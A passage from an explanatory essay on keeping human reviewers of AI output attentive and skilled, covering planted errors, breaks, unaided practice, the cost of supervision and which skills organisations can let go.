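An employer also can't tell from a missed error why the reviewer missed it. The employer could give her the same page again and tell her that it contains an error. If she then finds it, she probably hadn't looked carefully, and a break or a lighter workload may help. If she still can't find it, she needs training or practice.

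Mitchell and colleagues also propose less direct measures, such as how long people spend on each review and how often they object. These are harder to interpret, since a reviewer who objects less often may have stopped reading, or the AI system may have improved.

### Breaks and limits on reviewing time

Attention fades much faster than skill. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it made an unusually large jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, but not if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing. But in a 2020 study by Daniela Buser and colleagues, professional screeners worked for an hour without a clear decline in performance, so the right limit probably depends on the task.

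Checking AI can also be exhausting because there is too much to check. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, in which those whose work involved a high degree of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. He suggests limiting how many AI systems one person supervises and setting aside part of the day for other work. But he also points out that people can become inattentive when they have too little to do.

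Rotation could help with both fatigue and fading skill if reviewers spent the time away from AI doing the task themselves.

The evidence for these measures varies a lot, and most of it comes from outside AI oversight.

| Measure | Evidence so far | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Regular unaided work | Pilots with more recent practice flew better by hand | Whether it helps people catch AI errors |
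| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | People followed less wrong advice, but radiologists also followed less correct advice | Whether the effect lasts for months |
| Guidance without an answer | People learned more in short experiments | Whether it keeps experts in practice |
| Planted errors | More frequent targets and feedback reduced misses in visual searches | Whether they help with contracts or code |
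| Breaks and time limits | Helped in early laboratory work, with less clear results at airports | The best limits for people who approve AI agents' actions |
| Tracking reviewers' speed and objections | Proposed for AI agents | Whether it improves oversight |

### What the measures cost

Unaided practice takes up a larger share of working time as AI gets faster. Suppose a lawyer drafts one contract in 20 by hand and the rest with AI. If AI makes drafting twice as fast, her practice adds 5% to the total time she spends on contracts. If AI makes it ten times as fast, the same practice adds 45%. Employers are therefore more likely to accept a fixed number of hours of practice per month than a fixed share of cases.

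Supervision may also become more expensive. Hallsworth mentions a paper which finds that the more accurate an AI system is, the more it costs to pay someone to supervise it. One possible reason is that a reviewer who rarely finds errors has little incentive to look for them. If checking a result takes effort worth £1, a bonus of £10 for each error caught would cover the effort when one result in ten is wrong, but the bonus would have to be £1,000 when only one in a thousand is wrong.

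AI agents also lose much of their practical value to friction if people must review every action, as Passi and Singh note. Developers can limit the delay by letting an agent take harmless actions freely and requiring approval only before consequential ones. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest grouping related changes so people can review them together. Both measures depend on someone correctly predicting which actions will matter.

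Planted errors and timed reviews are forms of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge staff, and that people will adapt to whatever their employer measures. For example, a reviewer who knows her employer times her can leave a document open without reading it. Employers could reduce this problem by reporting results only for teams, but then they couldn't tell which reviewers need training.

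Competition makes these costs harder to bear. A firm that stops paying for practice saves money immediately, while the loss of skill may not cause a visible mistake for years. Airlines have less reason to cut simulator training because the law requires it of their competitors too. A similar rule for AI overseers could work in licensed professions such as medicine and law, which can already require their members to keep up their training. It would be harder to apply to freelance programmers or across countries. The weakening of Article 4 suggests that lawmakers will also face pressure to relax such rules.

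### Which skills to let go

People have good reasons to let some skills go, since time spent practising an obsolete skill could be used to learn how a new AI system fails. But judgements about what is obsolete can change. The US Naval Academy dropped lessons in navigating by the stars after satellite navigation became standard, then brought them back in 2015 because an enemy might disrupt the satellites.

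To decide whether a skill is worth keeping, an organisation can start by asking which errors people would miss without it. If an easy, independent check would catch those errors, as a proof checker catches an invalid step, most people can let the skill go. Remembering the exact commands of a programming language is probably one such skill, because a program with a wrong command usually fails at once, but knowing what the program ought to do is not.

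How to maintain the remaining skills depends on whether people could relearn them before a failure did serious harm. AccComp's accountants could relearn theirs in time, but a pilot in an emergency can't, so every pilot who may have to take over needs to stay in practice. Where there is more time, a few specialists may be enough to keep the skill alive, as long as they train successors and other people know how to reach them.

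Beginners may need to learn some skills they will later stop using, as Aristotle recommended for music. If getting past the novice stage matters as much for catching errors as it did in Anthropic's coding sessions, a law firm with a limited budget should spend more on having trainees draft contracts by hand than on keeping its senior lawyers' skills at their peak.

No organisation can be sure which parts of its work it needs to preserve. The workers who first made Fogbank couldn't have known to preserve its vital impurity, because they didn't know it mattered. Where people can't say exactly what makes their work succeed, it is safer to keep a few of them doing the whole job than to preserve only the parts that seem important.
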